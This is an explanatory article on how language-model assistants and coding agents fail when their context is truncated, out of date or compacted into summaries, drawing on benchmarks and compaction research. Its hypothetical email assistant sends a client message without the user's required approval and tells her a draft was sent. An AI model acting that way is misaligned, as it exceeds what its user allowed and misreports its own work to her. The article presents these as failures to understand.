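# How language models fail when their context is cut short, out of date or badly kept

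## What does a model have in front of it at each turn?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces a continuation of it. It keeps no record between calls. Chat assistants and coding agents built on such models seem to remember because ordinary software stores the conversation and sends it to the model again each time. This lets a user return on Thursday to a task from Monday. The model works from what it receives, and if that material is incomplete, out of date or wrong, the assistant may act against what it and the user settled earlier. This is a continuity failure, which can be as minor as a repeated question or as serious as a confidential email sent to the wrong person.

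The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, assembles the model's input, runs the tools the model requests and stores the history. A session is one continuing conversation or task whose history the harness carries from turn to turn. The context is everything the model receives on a single call. Models read and write in tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words. Google's *Understand and count tokens* puts 100 tokens at about 60 to 80 English words.

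Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the company's developer interface as stateless, meaning that each request must include the full conversation so far. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same arrangement at OpenAI, whose coding agent Codex resends its history with every request. OpenAI offers a setting that avoids this by pointing to an earlier response, but Codex doesn't use it, mainly to keep requests stateless and to serve customers who do not let OpenAI store their data. Google's *Manage application history* also makes developers responsible for storing the history, choosing which parts to send, and keeping the total under the model's limit. Anthropic has an exception in beta that changes only who holds the history between calls. Its server keeps the conversation and takes only the new messages, but such a thread expires five minutes after its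 last request.

The history may also be inaccurate. Anthropic's interface accepts earlier "assistant" messages that the model never wrote, so developers can set up a conversation as they like. The model has no separate record to check these messages against.

### One call of a coding agent

Bolin describes a small job in which a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The model receives a list of items, with the user's message last. The list starts with a system message, whose content OpenAI's server controls. The next items are descriptions of the tools for running commands on the user's machine, keeping a plan and searching the web, along with any tools the user has added. These are followed by instructions written for the particular model. Codex then adds a message that lists the folders it may write to and explains when it must ask before running a command.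 After that it adds any instructions from the developer, the user's standing preferences from several files, and a short note giving the current folder and the type of command shell. Each message has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in decreasing order of priority) that indicates how much weight the model should give it.

The model responds with some reasoning and a request to run a command that prints the README. It cannot run the command itself, so Codex runs it, appends the reasoning, the request and the output to the list, and sends the whole list again. The loop continues until the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool request. If the user complains that the diagram lacks a bike shed, Codex appends the model's message and the complaint, and a new turn begins with everything earlier still in the list. Bolin warns that a single turn could include hundreds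 of tool calls.

A model's reasoning from earlier turns is not always sent back with the rest of the conversation. Codex sends it back in an encrypted form that OpenAI's server can decrypt. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models keep earlier reasoning by default, as do the other recent Claude models, but for older models the interface removes it once the user has sent a new message. An older model's context can therefore contain a decision without the reasoning behind it.

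Some of the material comes from earlier sessions. A memory store holds notes outside the context, and the harness brings some of them back in later turns or sessions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps a file of notes on build commands, patterns in the code and mistakes to avoid. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* simulates a session with illustrative token counts. The system prompt takes 4,200 tokens, notes from earlier sessions take 680, the project's instructions take 1,800, and smaller items bring the total to 7,850 before the user types anything. The user's request to fix a login bug adds 45 tokens, and the first source file the agent opens adds 2,400.

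That simulation shows two gaps that users can easily miss. First, Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the notes file, whichever comes first, so a fact further down is stored but missing from the context at the start. Second, the agent can hand research to a subagent, a helper with a separate context, which starts without the conversation history. In the simulation, the subagent reads 6,100 tokens of files and returns a 420-token result. It loads the project's instruction file, but a rule that the user gave only in conversation won't be in its context unless the main agent includes that rule in the assignment.

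### How much fits

The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in on one call, and the model's output usually has to fit inside it too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for the company's flagship model, with up to 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output. Anthropic lists one million tokens for its recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and 200,000 for older ones such as Haiku 4.5. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Preview* lists 1,048,576 tokens for input and a separate 65,536 for output for a model from November 2025. Google's rule of thumb is that a million tokens is about 600,000 to 800,000 English words.

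Agents fill this space faster than the figures suggest. Most harnesses carry out compaction before the window is full, replacing the long history with a shorter version, usually a summary that a model writes. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) gives 95% of the window as an example threshold. According to Anthropic, the threshold in Claude Code depends on the model and the configuration, and users can set their own.

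Suppose a window of 200,000 tokens and a trigger at 90%. The system message, the tool descriptions and other fixed text take 20,000 tokens, and each tool call, with its result, adds 5,000. The number of calls before compaction is then

(0.9 × 200,000 − 20,000) ÷ 5,000 = 32.

Thirty-two calls is a modest amount of work for a coding agent. If the summary takes up 10,000 tokens, the next compaction happens after another 30 calls, and a 300-call job goes through nine compactions. Each one starts from what the previous one left because, as Tirmazi and colleagues point out, deployed agents carry the shortened version forward instead of returning to the full transcript. With the same settings, a million-token window lasts for 176 calls, so the 300-call job still triggers compaction.

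In the same example, the first request carries 20,000 tokens, the second 25,000, and so on up to 175,000 for the thirty-second. Resending the history this way adds up to 3.12 million tokens of input, although the history never exceeds 180,000. Providers reduce the cost with a prompt cache, which stores computation for text the model has already processed and is discarded after a period without use. At OpenAI's prices for GPT-6 Astra ($10 per million tokens of ordinary input, $12.50 to write to the cache, $1 to read from it), the input for those 32 requests would cost about $31 without a cache and about $5 if all the previously sent text were read from the cache. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists prices for caches that last five minutes and one hour.

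A cache works only when a new request begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one, and this affects how harnesses update the context. When the user changes folders mid-session, Codex appends a new description of the environment and leaves the old one in place, because editing it would break the match. The context then has two descriptions that name different current folders, and the model will use the right folder only if it follows the later one.

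The cache is not a form of memory. As Anthropic notes, cached text takes up space in the window like any other text, and caching changes only what the developer pays for it. Losing the cache should therefore add expense and delay, but no information should be lost, though faults in a large service can cause exceptions.

### Three defects in one mailbox

Suppose an assistant manages Ruth's email. On the first day, she tells it to show her every message to a client before sending it. This is a standing instruction, a rule that stays in force for later turns. The assistant's memory store holds her contacts, and at the end of each session a model writes notes on what the assistant did.

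After a busy week the context window is full, and the harness truncates the context by dropping the oldest messages. Chat interfaces such as claude.ai can work in this first-in, first-out way, according to Anthropic. Ruth's rule was in her first message, so it is among the first things dropped. When she next asks for a reply to a client, the assistant writes one and sends it, because nothing in its context rules that out. The rule may well survive in the harness's files, since agents often store the full transcript of a session, but it has no effect until something returns it to the model's context. A summary that omits the rule causes the same problem.

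Suppose Ruth's accountant changed firms in May, but the memory store still holds the old address. In June the assistant looks up the note and sends her tax papers to the old firm. The note is a stale memory, meaning that it was accurate when the assistant wrote it but is no longer true. The harness didn't lose or miscopy anything. Knowledge fixed at training time is a separate source of outdated answers, because a model learns only from data up to a cutoff (January 2026 for Claude Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*).

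On Wednesday the assistant drafts a reply to Ruth's landlord and saves it without sending. The notes for that session list the reply as sent. On Friday Ruth asks whether she owes anybody an answer, and the assistant, relying on the notes, tells her she does not. This record is degraded, because it was already wrong when it was written. Checking the note's age would not catch the error, since nothing has happened since Wednesday to make the note out of date. The error is visible in the tool results, where the mail program confirmed only that a draft was saved.

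### Presence, correctness and use

Ruth's assistant can also go wrong when its records are in order. Her rule can be in the context, complete and in her own words, and the assistant can still send the client's message without asking. Comparing this with the other cases, we can separate three questions about any piece of information: whether it was in the context, whether it was correct, and whether the model acted on it.

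| What happened | Present? | Correct? | Acted on? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The harness dropped Ruth's rule | No | The rule still held | No, it was out of reach |
| The store kept the accountant's old address | Yes | Not any more | Yes |
| The notes recorded an unsent draft as sent | Yes | Never | Yes |
| The assistant sent a client's message with the rule in view | Yes | Yes | No |

Ruth can't tell a dropped rule from an ignored one, because in both cases a client receives a message she hasn't approved. She would need to read the exact text of the request sent to the model, which users can rarely access. Claude Code's terminal, for instance, shows one line when the agent reads a file and doesn't display the system prompt or the notes from earlier sessions.

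Good behaviour also doesn't show whether a rule is still in the model's context. An assistant may ask before sending because its training made it cautious in general, even after the harness has dropped the rule. It therefore helps to measure retention (the share of instructions or facts still present after compaction) separately from compliance (the share of cases in which the model acts as an instruction requires). Compliance alone cannot show how much of a failure is due to missing text.

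Checking whether the context is correct requires evidence from outside it. The accountant's old address looks no different from a current one, and the false note about the landlord looks no different from a true one. A person or a tool has to check the accountant's current address, or look in the outbox to verify the note. Following the context more faithfully doesn't help in either case, and it makes the model more likely to send the tax papers to the old firm.

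A larger window makes it more likely that the information a model needs is present, because the harness can keep more of the history before it has to drop or summarise anything. It doesn't update an old address or correct a note that was false from the start. It may also make the model worse at using the information it has. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall fall as the number of tokens grows, an effect that engineers call context rot.

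## How well does a model use what is still in its context?

Researchers test for context rot by keeping a question fixed and adding text around it. How much performance drops depends heavily on the task. The best current models can find a plainly stated fact among half a million tokens, but they often fail to keep track of something that changes many times in a text of that length.

### Position and length in the early tests

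*Lost in the Middle* (2023), by Nelson Liu and colleagues, made it standard to test how the position of information in the context affects a model's accuracy. Liu's team gave models a question and a set of documents, only one of which held the answer, and varied that document's position. In another test, the model had to return the value stored under a given key in a long data file. According to *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024), accuracy was lowest when the answer was in the middle of the context and improved towards either end, and no model did equally well at every position.

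Later work found a less regular pattern. *HELMET* (2024) placed answers at six depths in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Models generally did best with answers near the end, and on long inputs they often did better with answers in the middle than at the start. Training may explain part of the effect. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) reports that a small model had much less trouble with information in the middle of its input after training on questions whose answers depended on short passages anywhere in a long text.

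*RULER* (2024) measured how much of an advertised context window a model can really use. All 17 models had perfect results on the "needle in a haystack", the popular test at the time, in which a model must retrieve one sentence hidden in a long unrelated text. But on RULER's other tasks, such as following a chain of references and combining scattered facts, almost all of them got worse as the input grew from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. Some copied passages from the context without answering the question, or fell back on what they had learned in training.

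### The same question in a longer text

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), by Hong, Troynikov and Huber, tried to separate the effect of length from that of difficulty. Harder questions often come with longer texts, so a falling score may reflect either. The researchers wrote their own questions and needles and kept each pair the same while varying only the surrounding text, across eight lengths and 11 needle positions. They tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

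Performance fell in every experiment as the text got longer, and it fell faster when the needle's wording was further in meaning from the question. The stronger models could match even these needles to their questions in a short text, so the matching was not too hard in itself. The needle's position made no notable difference on this task.

Chroma also added distractors, sentences that resemble the answer but don't answer the question. One question asked for the best writing advice the narrator had received from a college classmate, and the distractors included advice from a college professor and from a high school classmate. One distractor lowered the scores, four lowered them further, and the effect was larger in longer texts. Claude models tended to reply that they could find no answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. An agent's working history contains many such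 near matches, including earlier drafts, old versions of a file, and last week's request for almost the same thing.

A more realistic experiment used 306 questions about past conversations between a user and an assistant. The full histories averaged about 113,000 tokens, and trimmed versions with only the relevant parts averaged about 300. Every model did significantly better on the trimmed versions. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the full history lacked the dates it needed, although they were there. A user would reasonably conclude from that reply that the harness had dropped the dates.

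This comparison probably overstates what trimming would achieve in practice, because the researchers already knew which lines mattered. A harness has to select lines without that knowledge, and will sometimes leave out one that matters. Chroma also has a commercial interest in the result, because it works on retrieval, which means finding such lines. It has released the code so that others can repeat the tests.

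*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) reports a median accuracy loss of 10.4 percentage points among 26 models when the context for questions about documents grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. Llama 3.3 70B lost 28.3 points, and one model lost nothing. With the longer context, most models also invented more answers about things the documents never mentioned. GLM 4.5 Air's rate of invented answers rose from 3.37% to 12.43%.

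### Attention dilution

One common explanation starts from how a model reads its context. Most language models use a design called the transformer, in which many small components, called attention heads, draw information from earlier tokens. A head gives each token a score *s* according to how relevant it appears at that moment. It then turns the scores into weights with a formula called softmax:

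*w*ᵢ = e^(*s*ᵢ) ÷ (e^(*s*₁) + e^(*s*₂) + … + e^(*s*ₙ))

An attention head's output is a weighted mix of information from all the tokens. The weights add up to 1, so each token added to the context reduces the weights of the others, however low its own score.

Take a toy case with one relevant token and *n* distractors. The distractors all have the same score, and the relevant token's score is 8 higher. Its weight is then

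e⁸ ÷ (e⁸ + *n*), where e⁸ is about 2,981.

With 1,000 distractors, the relevant token gets a weight of about 0.75. With 10,000 it gets 0.23, and with 100,000 it gets 0.03. The token is still in the context and its score hasn't changed, but it now contributes only a small part of the head's output. Near matches reduce the weight much more than ordinary distractors do. With 1,000 ordinary distractors, adding four that score only 1 below the relevant token cuts its weight from 0.75 to 0.36.

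This effect is called attention dilution. It fits the falling scores, but that doesn't show that it causes them. A real model has many heads in many layers, and a token that gets little weight in one head may get a lot in another. Later layers can also amplify a weak signal. Training can widen the gap in attention scores, and the gap needn't widen by much, because the required gap grows only with the logarithm of the number of distractors. With 100,000 distractors, raising the gap from 8 to 12.6 restores the weight of 0.75.

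One of Chroma's results is also hard to explain by the length of the text alone. All 18 models did better when the researchers shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text into random order than when they kept the original, coherent essays. Shuffling didn't change the amount of text, and the order of the distractors makes no difference in the toy case. To show that dilution is the cause, researchers would have to measure the weights inside a model, change them, and see whether the answers changed too. Chroma didn't attempt this and leaves the mechanism open.

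### Frontier models in 2026

Two recent benchmarks cover much newer models. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models at eight lengths from 8,000 to one million tokens. Its scores average a model's results over all lengths up to a limit, with more weight on the longer ones. The "basic operations" in the table are finding, combining and reasoning over items in artificial texts. The "applied tasks" are answering questions from documents, learning from examples, understanding code and remembering conversations.

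| Model | Basic operations, to 128K | Basic operations, to 1M | Applied tasks, to 128K | Applied tasks, to 1M |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 77.2 | 72.9 | 64.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.4 | 78.6 | 65.7 | 56.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 86.4 | 66.3 | 75.0 | 66.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 82.5 | 56.6 | 65.3 | 53.7 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 lose between 12% and 14% of their scores on both kinds of task when the limit rises to a million tokens. The loss at a million tokens itself is probably larger, since these averages include the shorter lengths. On Huang and colleagues' overall score, Claude Opus 4.6 loses only 8.5% and the average model 24.3%, but these losses look smaller because a third component of the score uses texts of fixed length and can't fall. Some models' losses are also inflated because the testing software cut the middle out of any text too long for a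 model's window. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, drops from 66.4 at 128,000 tokens to 54.4 at 256,000, and Huang and colleagues warn that sudden falls past 128,000 can reflect a window that is too small.

Many models lose relatively little on code. The largest losses are in finding information and answering questions from documents, where several models lose more than 40% of their scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview still scores 98.3 at learning from examples at a limit of a million tokens, but its retrieval score falls from 85.0 to 49.7. ATLAS uses a difficult form of retrieval, in which the model must pick out the right item from several similar ones. Chroma's distractors lowered performance in the same situation.

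In *LEAPS*, Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026) tested even newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on inputs of 512,000 tokens. The models scored close to the maximum on ordinary recall, where the answer is stated in the text, but did much worse on state tracking and pattern learning. State tracking means working out how things stand after a long series of changes. Pattern learning means inferring someone's habits from many examples, such as a chess player's style from past games.

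In one state-tracking task, the model reads a long list of swaps between cups and has to say where the balls end up. Each step is trivial, and a patient person could get every answer right, but one missed swap can make the final answer wrong. On this task and two similar ones, about piles of coins and market orders, the frontier models often did no better than a crude baseline such as guessing. In a separate comparison, the scores of selected models on LEAPS tasks fell by up to 80% between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens.

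Letting a model reason for longer before it answers does not reliably help. Qwen 3.5 wrote out the cup swaps one at a time and reached its output limit at swap 817. Raising the limit helped some models up to about 16,000 tokens, but not beyond that. ATLAS found that performance drops less as the context gets longer for most models with a reasoning mode than for those without one, but the two groups also differ in other ways, so reasoning may not be the cause.

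The gap has therefore nearly closed for looking up a stated fact and narrowed for choosing between similar facts, but it remains wide for tracking changes. Neither benchmark includes GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

An agent's context is largely a record of changes, from which the model has to work out the current state. This state-tracking problem is very short when Codex appends a new description of the current folder and leaves the old one in place, but long in a project with hundreds of edits and several reversed decisions.

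### Do retrieval tests give a fair picture of real work?

These tests may make the problem look worse than it is, because agents seldom have to work everything out from memory. In the LEAPS code task, a model sees some files and a long series of edits and must give a few lines as they now stand, whereas a coding agent could just open the file. Yen and colleagues also told the models not to use code on the state-tracking tasks, although a short script would solve the cup problem. They wanted to test what a model can do unaided, since many real tasks have no such shortcut. Ruth's assistant can check her outbox with a tool, but it has to work out what she and her landlord have agreed from their forty emails.

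Needle tests understate the problem because they usually require a model to find only one distinctive sentence, often in nearly the same words as the question. The models with perfect needle scores in RULER and those with near-perfect recall in LEAPS did poorly on other tasks at the same lengths.

Retrieval scores also poorly predict which models will do well at applied tasks. Among the 26 models in ATLAS, retrieval and code scores at 128,000 tokens had almost no correlation (0.07, where 1 means identical rankings). GPT-5.2 ranked third on basic operations and twelfth on applied tasks, while Kimi-K2.6 ranked eighteenth and sixth.

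*FronTalk* (2026) is a benchmark closer to ordinary work, in which a simulated user builds a website with a model over many turns and the context can exceed 100,000 tokens. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro handled the length fairly well, while Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1 started well before their performance dropped sharply. On a subset of 12 dialogues, Claude Sonnet 4 could do better with a smaller context window, even one of 10,000 tokens, so the older material apparently hurt more than it helped. It still did much worse than when it received the work in a single turn, which suggests that length was not the only problem.

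### Instructions that arrive in pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested how well models use what is still in their context. They split 600 complete instructions, for tasks such as writing code, querying a database or solving an arithmetic problem, into small pieces. A second model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. They tested fifteen models in more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

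When an instruction was split across several messages, the models scored on average 39% lower than when they received the original in one message. Splitting had not damaged the instructions, because models given the same pieces in a single message kept 95.1% of their original performance. Length wasn't the cause either, since most of the tasks were short, and in a smaller experiment GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini had the same problem in conversations of only two turns.

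The main cause appears to be that models answer too early and then stick to their answers. In one of the maths problems, Jay wants 60 snowballs and makes 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before it learns about the melting will say three hours. The correct answer is five, because Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour. Once the model learns about the melting, it has every fact it needs, but its wrong answer is also still in its context, and Laban and colleagues found that models rely too heavily on their earlier attempts. Models also give too much weight to the first and last turns and too little to those in between.

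Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times to see whether the models had become less able or only less consistent. Scores near the top of the range fell by just 16%, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. The same model may therefore succeed on one run and fail on another, even with the same information.

In a further test, the user ended the conversation by repeating every piece in one message. This raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 76.6, still below the 90.9 it scored when given that material alone. The correct information was present and recent in both cases, so the earlier conversation, including the model's own mistakes, probably caused the remaining gap.

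The user in the experiment was a program that gave out requirements one at a time, which real people don't usually do. Laban and colleagues think real conversations may go worse, because their simulated user stayed on topic and eventually supplied everything the model needed. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the 39% figure may not apply to current models.

### Rules that fade as a conversation goes on

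Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, reports that standing "do not" rules weaken as a conversation gets longer, while "do" rules persist. The study covered 12 models and 4,416 trials. In each trial, a model investigated a fault in a web application, and on the second turn it read a policy file with eight rules. Three rules required something in every response, such as an incident number, and five banned something, such as bullet points or the word "however". At a chosen turn between 5 and 25, the user asked for a long report on the incident, and a program checked the report against the rules.

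Mistral Large 3 followed the ban on bullet points in 73% of reports at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25, but it included the incident number every time. The policy file stayed in the context throughout, and the longest trials reached only about 35,000 tokens, far below the limits of modern context windows.

The other rules don't split as clearly into "do" and "do not". Gamage has results for each separate rule in only four models. In Mistral Large 3, compliance with the ban on code blocks also fell, from 100% to 53%, but it stayed at 87% or higher for the other three bans. Qwen 3.5's compliance with the ban on bullet points fell from 60% to 10%, but it also broke a "do" rule, failing more than half the time to end its responses with a required tag. Nemotron 120B was erratic on rules of both kinds. Gemma 4 31B broke no rule at any depth in the basic version of the test. The evidence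 for a general difference between "do" and "do not" rules is therefore weaker than the paper's title suggests, and much of it comes from bullet points, which models readily use in a long report.

Gamage attributes the decline to attention dilution but did not measure attention, and the extra tests only partly fit that explanation. Adding 20 descriptions of cloud-computing tools, totaling about 10,000 tokens, made Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B break rules more often. Slightly longer neutral descriptions produced 38% of that increase in Gemini and none of it in Llama, so the content of the added text mattered more than its length.

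Imitation could also explain the pattern. Each response that includes the incident number gives the model an example to copy, but a response without bullet points contains nothing to copy. Once the model mistakenly uses a bullet point, that becomes an example too. Gamage acknowledges that the experiment can't distinguish imitation from dilution.

All eight rules concern formatting, and Gamage did not test whether compliance with rules such as "never reveal a password" fades at the same rate. The model also read the rules in a file rather than in its system message, which has higher priority and where they might last longer. Ruth's rule, "Show me every message to a client before sending it", is worded as something to do but works as a ban on sending messages she hasn't seen. We can't tell from Gamage's results whether compliance with it would follow the pattern for instructions to do something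 or the pattern for bans.

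## How are long histories shortened, and does the task suffer?

The models in Gamage's trials broke rules that were still in their context. When a harness shortens a history, it removes the text itself, and the model has to continue from whatever replaces it. Whether the task suffers seems to depend mostly on whether the agent can recover the missing information elsewhere. Coding agents often can, because their work is in files, and some maintain their scores through a dozen or more compactions.

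### One compaction, step by step

Compaction starts with a count. The harness compares the length of the history, *h*, with a set fraction *f* of the window *W*, and compacts once

*h* ≥ *f* × *W*.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, report that compaction usually starts when the window is 90% to 95% full. *Slipstream* (2026), which proposes checking each summary against the agent's later work, reports that many systems compact well before the window is full to avoid context rot. Some room has to remain in any case, because the usual next step is to send a model the whole history with a request for a summary, and both have to fit.

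Tirmazi and colleagues follow a short Codex session through this process. A user asks Codex to fix a type error in a file called main.py. The model reads the file, finds the fault on line 42, patches it and runs the tests. The long test output takes the history past the limit, so Codex sends the conversation to the model with a fixed request for a summary. The summary replaces the conversation, and the model works from it on the next call. If the summary leaves out the test failures, the agent may not finish the repair. If it leaves out the diagnosis, the agent may have to work it out again, and if it leaves out the user's request, the agent no longer has a record of the task.

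OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, uses a short prompt to request a summary of what the agent has done, what it is doing now, which files it is changing, what comes next, which of the user's constraints should persist, and which technical decisions it made and why. OpenCode then puts the summary into a fresh context with the system prompt and an instruction to continue. It leaves out the user's original message, so the contents of that message are kept only if the summary restates them. Other designs, such as *AutoCompact* (2026), copy the original task into the new context word for word.

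Agents build each summary on the last one because summarising the full transcript again for every query would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that, with Claude Fable 5, reading a history of 800,000 tokens and writing a summary of 100,000 costs $13, and the writing alone takes about 26 minutes. The next query would cost at least as much again. But Codex warns its users that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate.

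### What each strategy keeps

Summarising is the most common method, but a harness can also shorten a history by choosing which parts to send.

| Strategy | What the model still receives | What disappears from the context |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep recent turns | The latest messages | Everything older |
| Keep the first and last turns | The opening and the latest messages | The middle of the conversation |
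| Clear old tool results | All messages and tool requests, with recent results | Old file contents, search results and command output |
| Summarise | A summary, sometimes with the original task or the latest turns | Everything the summary omits |
| Summarise and save the history to a file | The summary and the file's location | The same as for a summary, until the agent opens the file |

These methods would affect Ruth's email assistant differently. She gave her rule about client messages in her first message, so the rule is lost if the harness keeps only recent turns, but not if it keeps the first and last ones. A rule she added midweek would eventually be lost either way. Clearing old tool results keeps her rules but removes the mail program's confirmation that it had only saved a draft. A summary might keep all of this or none of it, and Ruth can't tell in advance.

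Tirmazi and colleagues found two of these strategies in OpenAI's Assistants interface, which can keep a set number of recent messages or drop messages from the middle. Codex and Google's Gemini CLI rely on summaries. Claude Code first tries steps that take less computation, such as compressing large tool outputs, and summarises if they aren't enough. OpenCode can clear old tool results as well as summarise.

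Clearing tool results frees more space than one might expect. Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity Trap*, found that tool results made up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn of SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent. Take the earlier example of a 200,000-token window, a trigger at 90%, 20,000 tokens of fixed text and 5,000 tokens for each tool call. If 84% of each call is the tool result, an old call shrinks from 5,000 tokens to 800 once the harness clears it. Keeping the ten latest results, the harness reaches the limit after *n* calls, where

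20,000 + 10 × 5,000 + (*n* − 10) × 800 = 180,000.

This gives about 147 calls, compared with 32 when the harness clears nothing. The history still grows because the requests and the model's reasoning remain, so a long enough job will also need a summary or some other cut.

Saving the history to a file takes almost no resources and keeps all of it, so engineers sometimes call it lossless. But the model loses whatever the summary omits unless the agent opens the file, and the agent needs some sign that something is missing to do that. If the summary omits Ruth's rule, the assistant has no obvious reason to look for it.

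Engineers can also reduce what a model uses without changing the text. As a model reads, it stores intermediate results for each token, which its attention heads use to draw on earlier parts of the context. These results take up a lot of memory in a long session, so methods such as H2O and StreamingLLM discard them for tokens that appear to matter little. The discarding happens inside the software that runs the model, so the harness still sends the full history and there is no summary where a person could see what was lost. When a prompt cache expires, by contrast, the provider computes the same results again. Most agent developers can control only the text they send. Tirmazi and colleagues point out that these developers can't use methods like H2O because they reach models through hosted services, often can't modify the software that runs them, and switch between several models.

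### How much can a short summary hold?

*Context Compaction Theory*, by Tirmazi and colleagues, treats compaction as a game. A compaction method receives a history made up of separate items, such as error messages and decisions, and has to reduce it to at most *B* bits. An adversary then asks a question, which the model must answer using only the shortened version. The method has to shorten the history before the question is known, just as a harness usually has to compact before it is known what the user will ask later.

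The game has two versions. In the selection game, the method can only keep or drop items, as a harness does when it clears old tool results. In the generation game, it can write any message that fits in *B* bits, as a summariser does.

The main theorem links the generation game to an older problem in computer science, one-way communication. In that problem, Alice holds some data and sends one message to Bob, who then has to answer a question that Alice hasn't seen. The theorem is that the smallest budget *B* that keeps the error at or below ε is exactly the length of the shortest message that lets Bob do equally well. The proof is short because the two problems have the same parts, with the summariser in Alice's role and the model that later reads the summary in Bob's. The theorem is useful because mathematicians have already worked out the shortest message for many kinds of question, and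 those limits now apply to every possible summary.

Suppose an agent lists the outside software packages that a project depends on, and the harness then compacts the history. Later the user asks whether any of them appears on a new list of packages with known security faults. The user's list could name any package at all, so a summary that always gives the right answer must determine the project's list exactly. With *N* dependencies out of *U* possible packages, it needs at least

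*N* × log₂(*U* ÷ *N*) bits.

Identifying exactly which 1,000 dependencies are used, out of about a million possible packages (2²⁰), takes at least roughly 10,000 bits. Listing them with a 20-bit code for each package takes 20,000 bits, so no summariser can save more than about half.

Another theorem shows that a written message can sometimes do the same job as a selection in much less space. Say an agent has checked some of a project's 1,024 files and must later state exactly which ones. A message can record this with one yes-or-no mark per file, or 1,024 bits. A method that can only keep or drop file names, at 10 bits each, needs room for 10,240 bits, because the agent may have checked every file. In general, the selection needs log₂ *n* times as much space for *n* items.

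The theory covers only a single compaction, and Tirmazi and colleagues leave open how errors build up over many. It also assumes that whoever asks the question hasn't seen the summary, so it doesn't apply to someone who reads the summary and then asks about a gap. Finally, it measures how much information a message must carry, without showing that a language model could write or decode that message. A result that *some* message of a given size would work may therefore have little practical use, but a result that no message of that size would work holds for any model.

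To see how a real service compares, Tirmazi and colleagues put 15,000 web addresses, about 500,000 tokens, into the context of Claude Opus 4.8 and compacted it with Anthropic's own service. The instructions said that the summary would be used only to check whether a given address had been in the set. They then asked 200 such questions in each of three runs, half of them about addresses in the set.

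The error rates were 0.505, 0.535 and 0.555, no better than guessing. When the researchers skipped compaction and left all the addresses in the context, the error rate was 0.02. The model could therefore use the full list, and the errors came from losing it. Each summary was only about 14,000 bits, or roughly 1,800 characters. It described the kinds of addresses in the set, such as fake PayPal pages and sites about Montreal, which is of little use for deciding whether a particular address was there.

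A Bloom filter, a compact data structure designed for this type of question, would be wrong about a third of the time at the same size. That is a demanding standard for a model that writes prose, and few people would want an agent to keep 15,000 addresses in a summary. An agent with access to files could save the list and search it quickly.

### Task scores on long jobs

Salle and colleagues tested compaction on work of this kind, in which agents have many hours and can use files. They ran three benchmarks in one harness, OpenCode, so that differences between harnesses could not affect the results. In PaperBench, an agent has to reproduce a machine-learning paper from scratch. In ProgramBench, it has to rebuild a program that it can run but whose source code it can't see. In PostTrainBench, it gets up to ten hours to train a small language model on one graphics processor.

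They first varied the threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, with the model writing its own summaries. A lower threshold means more compactions, each of which can lose information. At 160,000 tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 4.9 compactions per run, GPT-5.4 about 15 and GPT-5.3-Codex about 28. At 380,000, all three averaged two or fewer.

The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both have windows of about a million tokens, barely changed with the compaction threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, scored 0.38 on PaperBench at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 from 260,000 tokens up, where it matched the others. Its ProgramBench scores stayed roughly level. The PostTrainBench results varied too much to support a conclusion. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview compacted only about once per run even at the lowest threshold, so its results show little about the threshold's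 effect.

Next they fixed the threshold at 160,000 tokens and compared the default summary with four variations. One also cleared old tool results, one saved the full history to a file, one removed older reasoning before summarising, and one had the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 write the summary. The table shows the effect on PaperBench scores.

| Change from the default summary | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
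| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear old tool results | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Save the history to a file | Little change | Little change | 0.38 to about 0.24 |
| Remove older reasoning | No drop | 0.59 to 0.43 | No drop |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 writes the summary | Little change | 0.59 to 0.43 | 0.38 to 0.18 |

No variation clearly beat the default on any of the three benchmarks, and on ProgramBench the choice of variation made no significant difference. The PaperBench losses also depend on the model. A developer who tested Haiku's summaries only with Claude Opus 4.6 would conclude that a cheap summariser is good enough, but would then get much worse results using it with GPT-5.4. Haiku and Opus might work well together because they come from the same company, but the experiment didn't test this.

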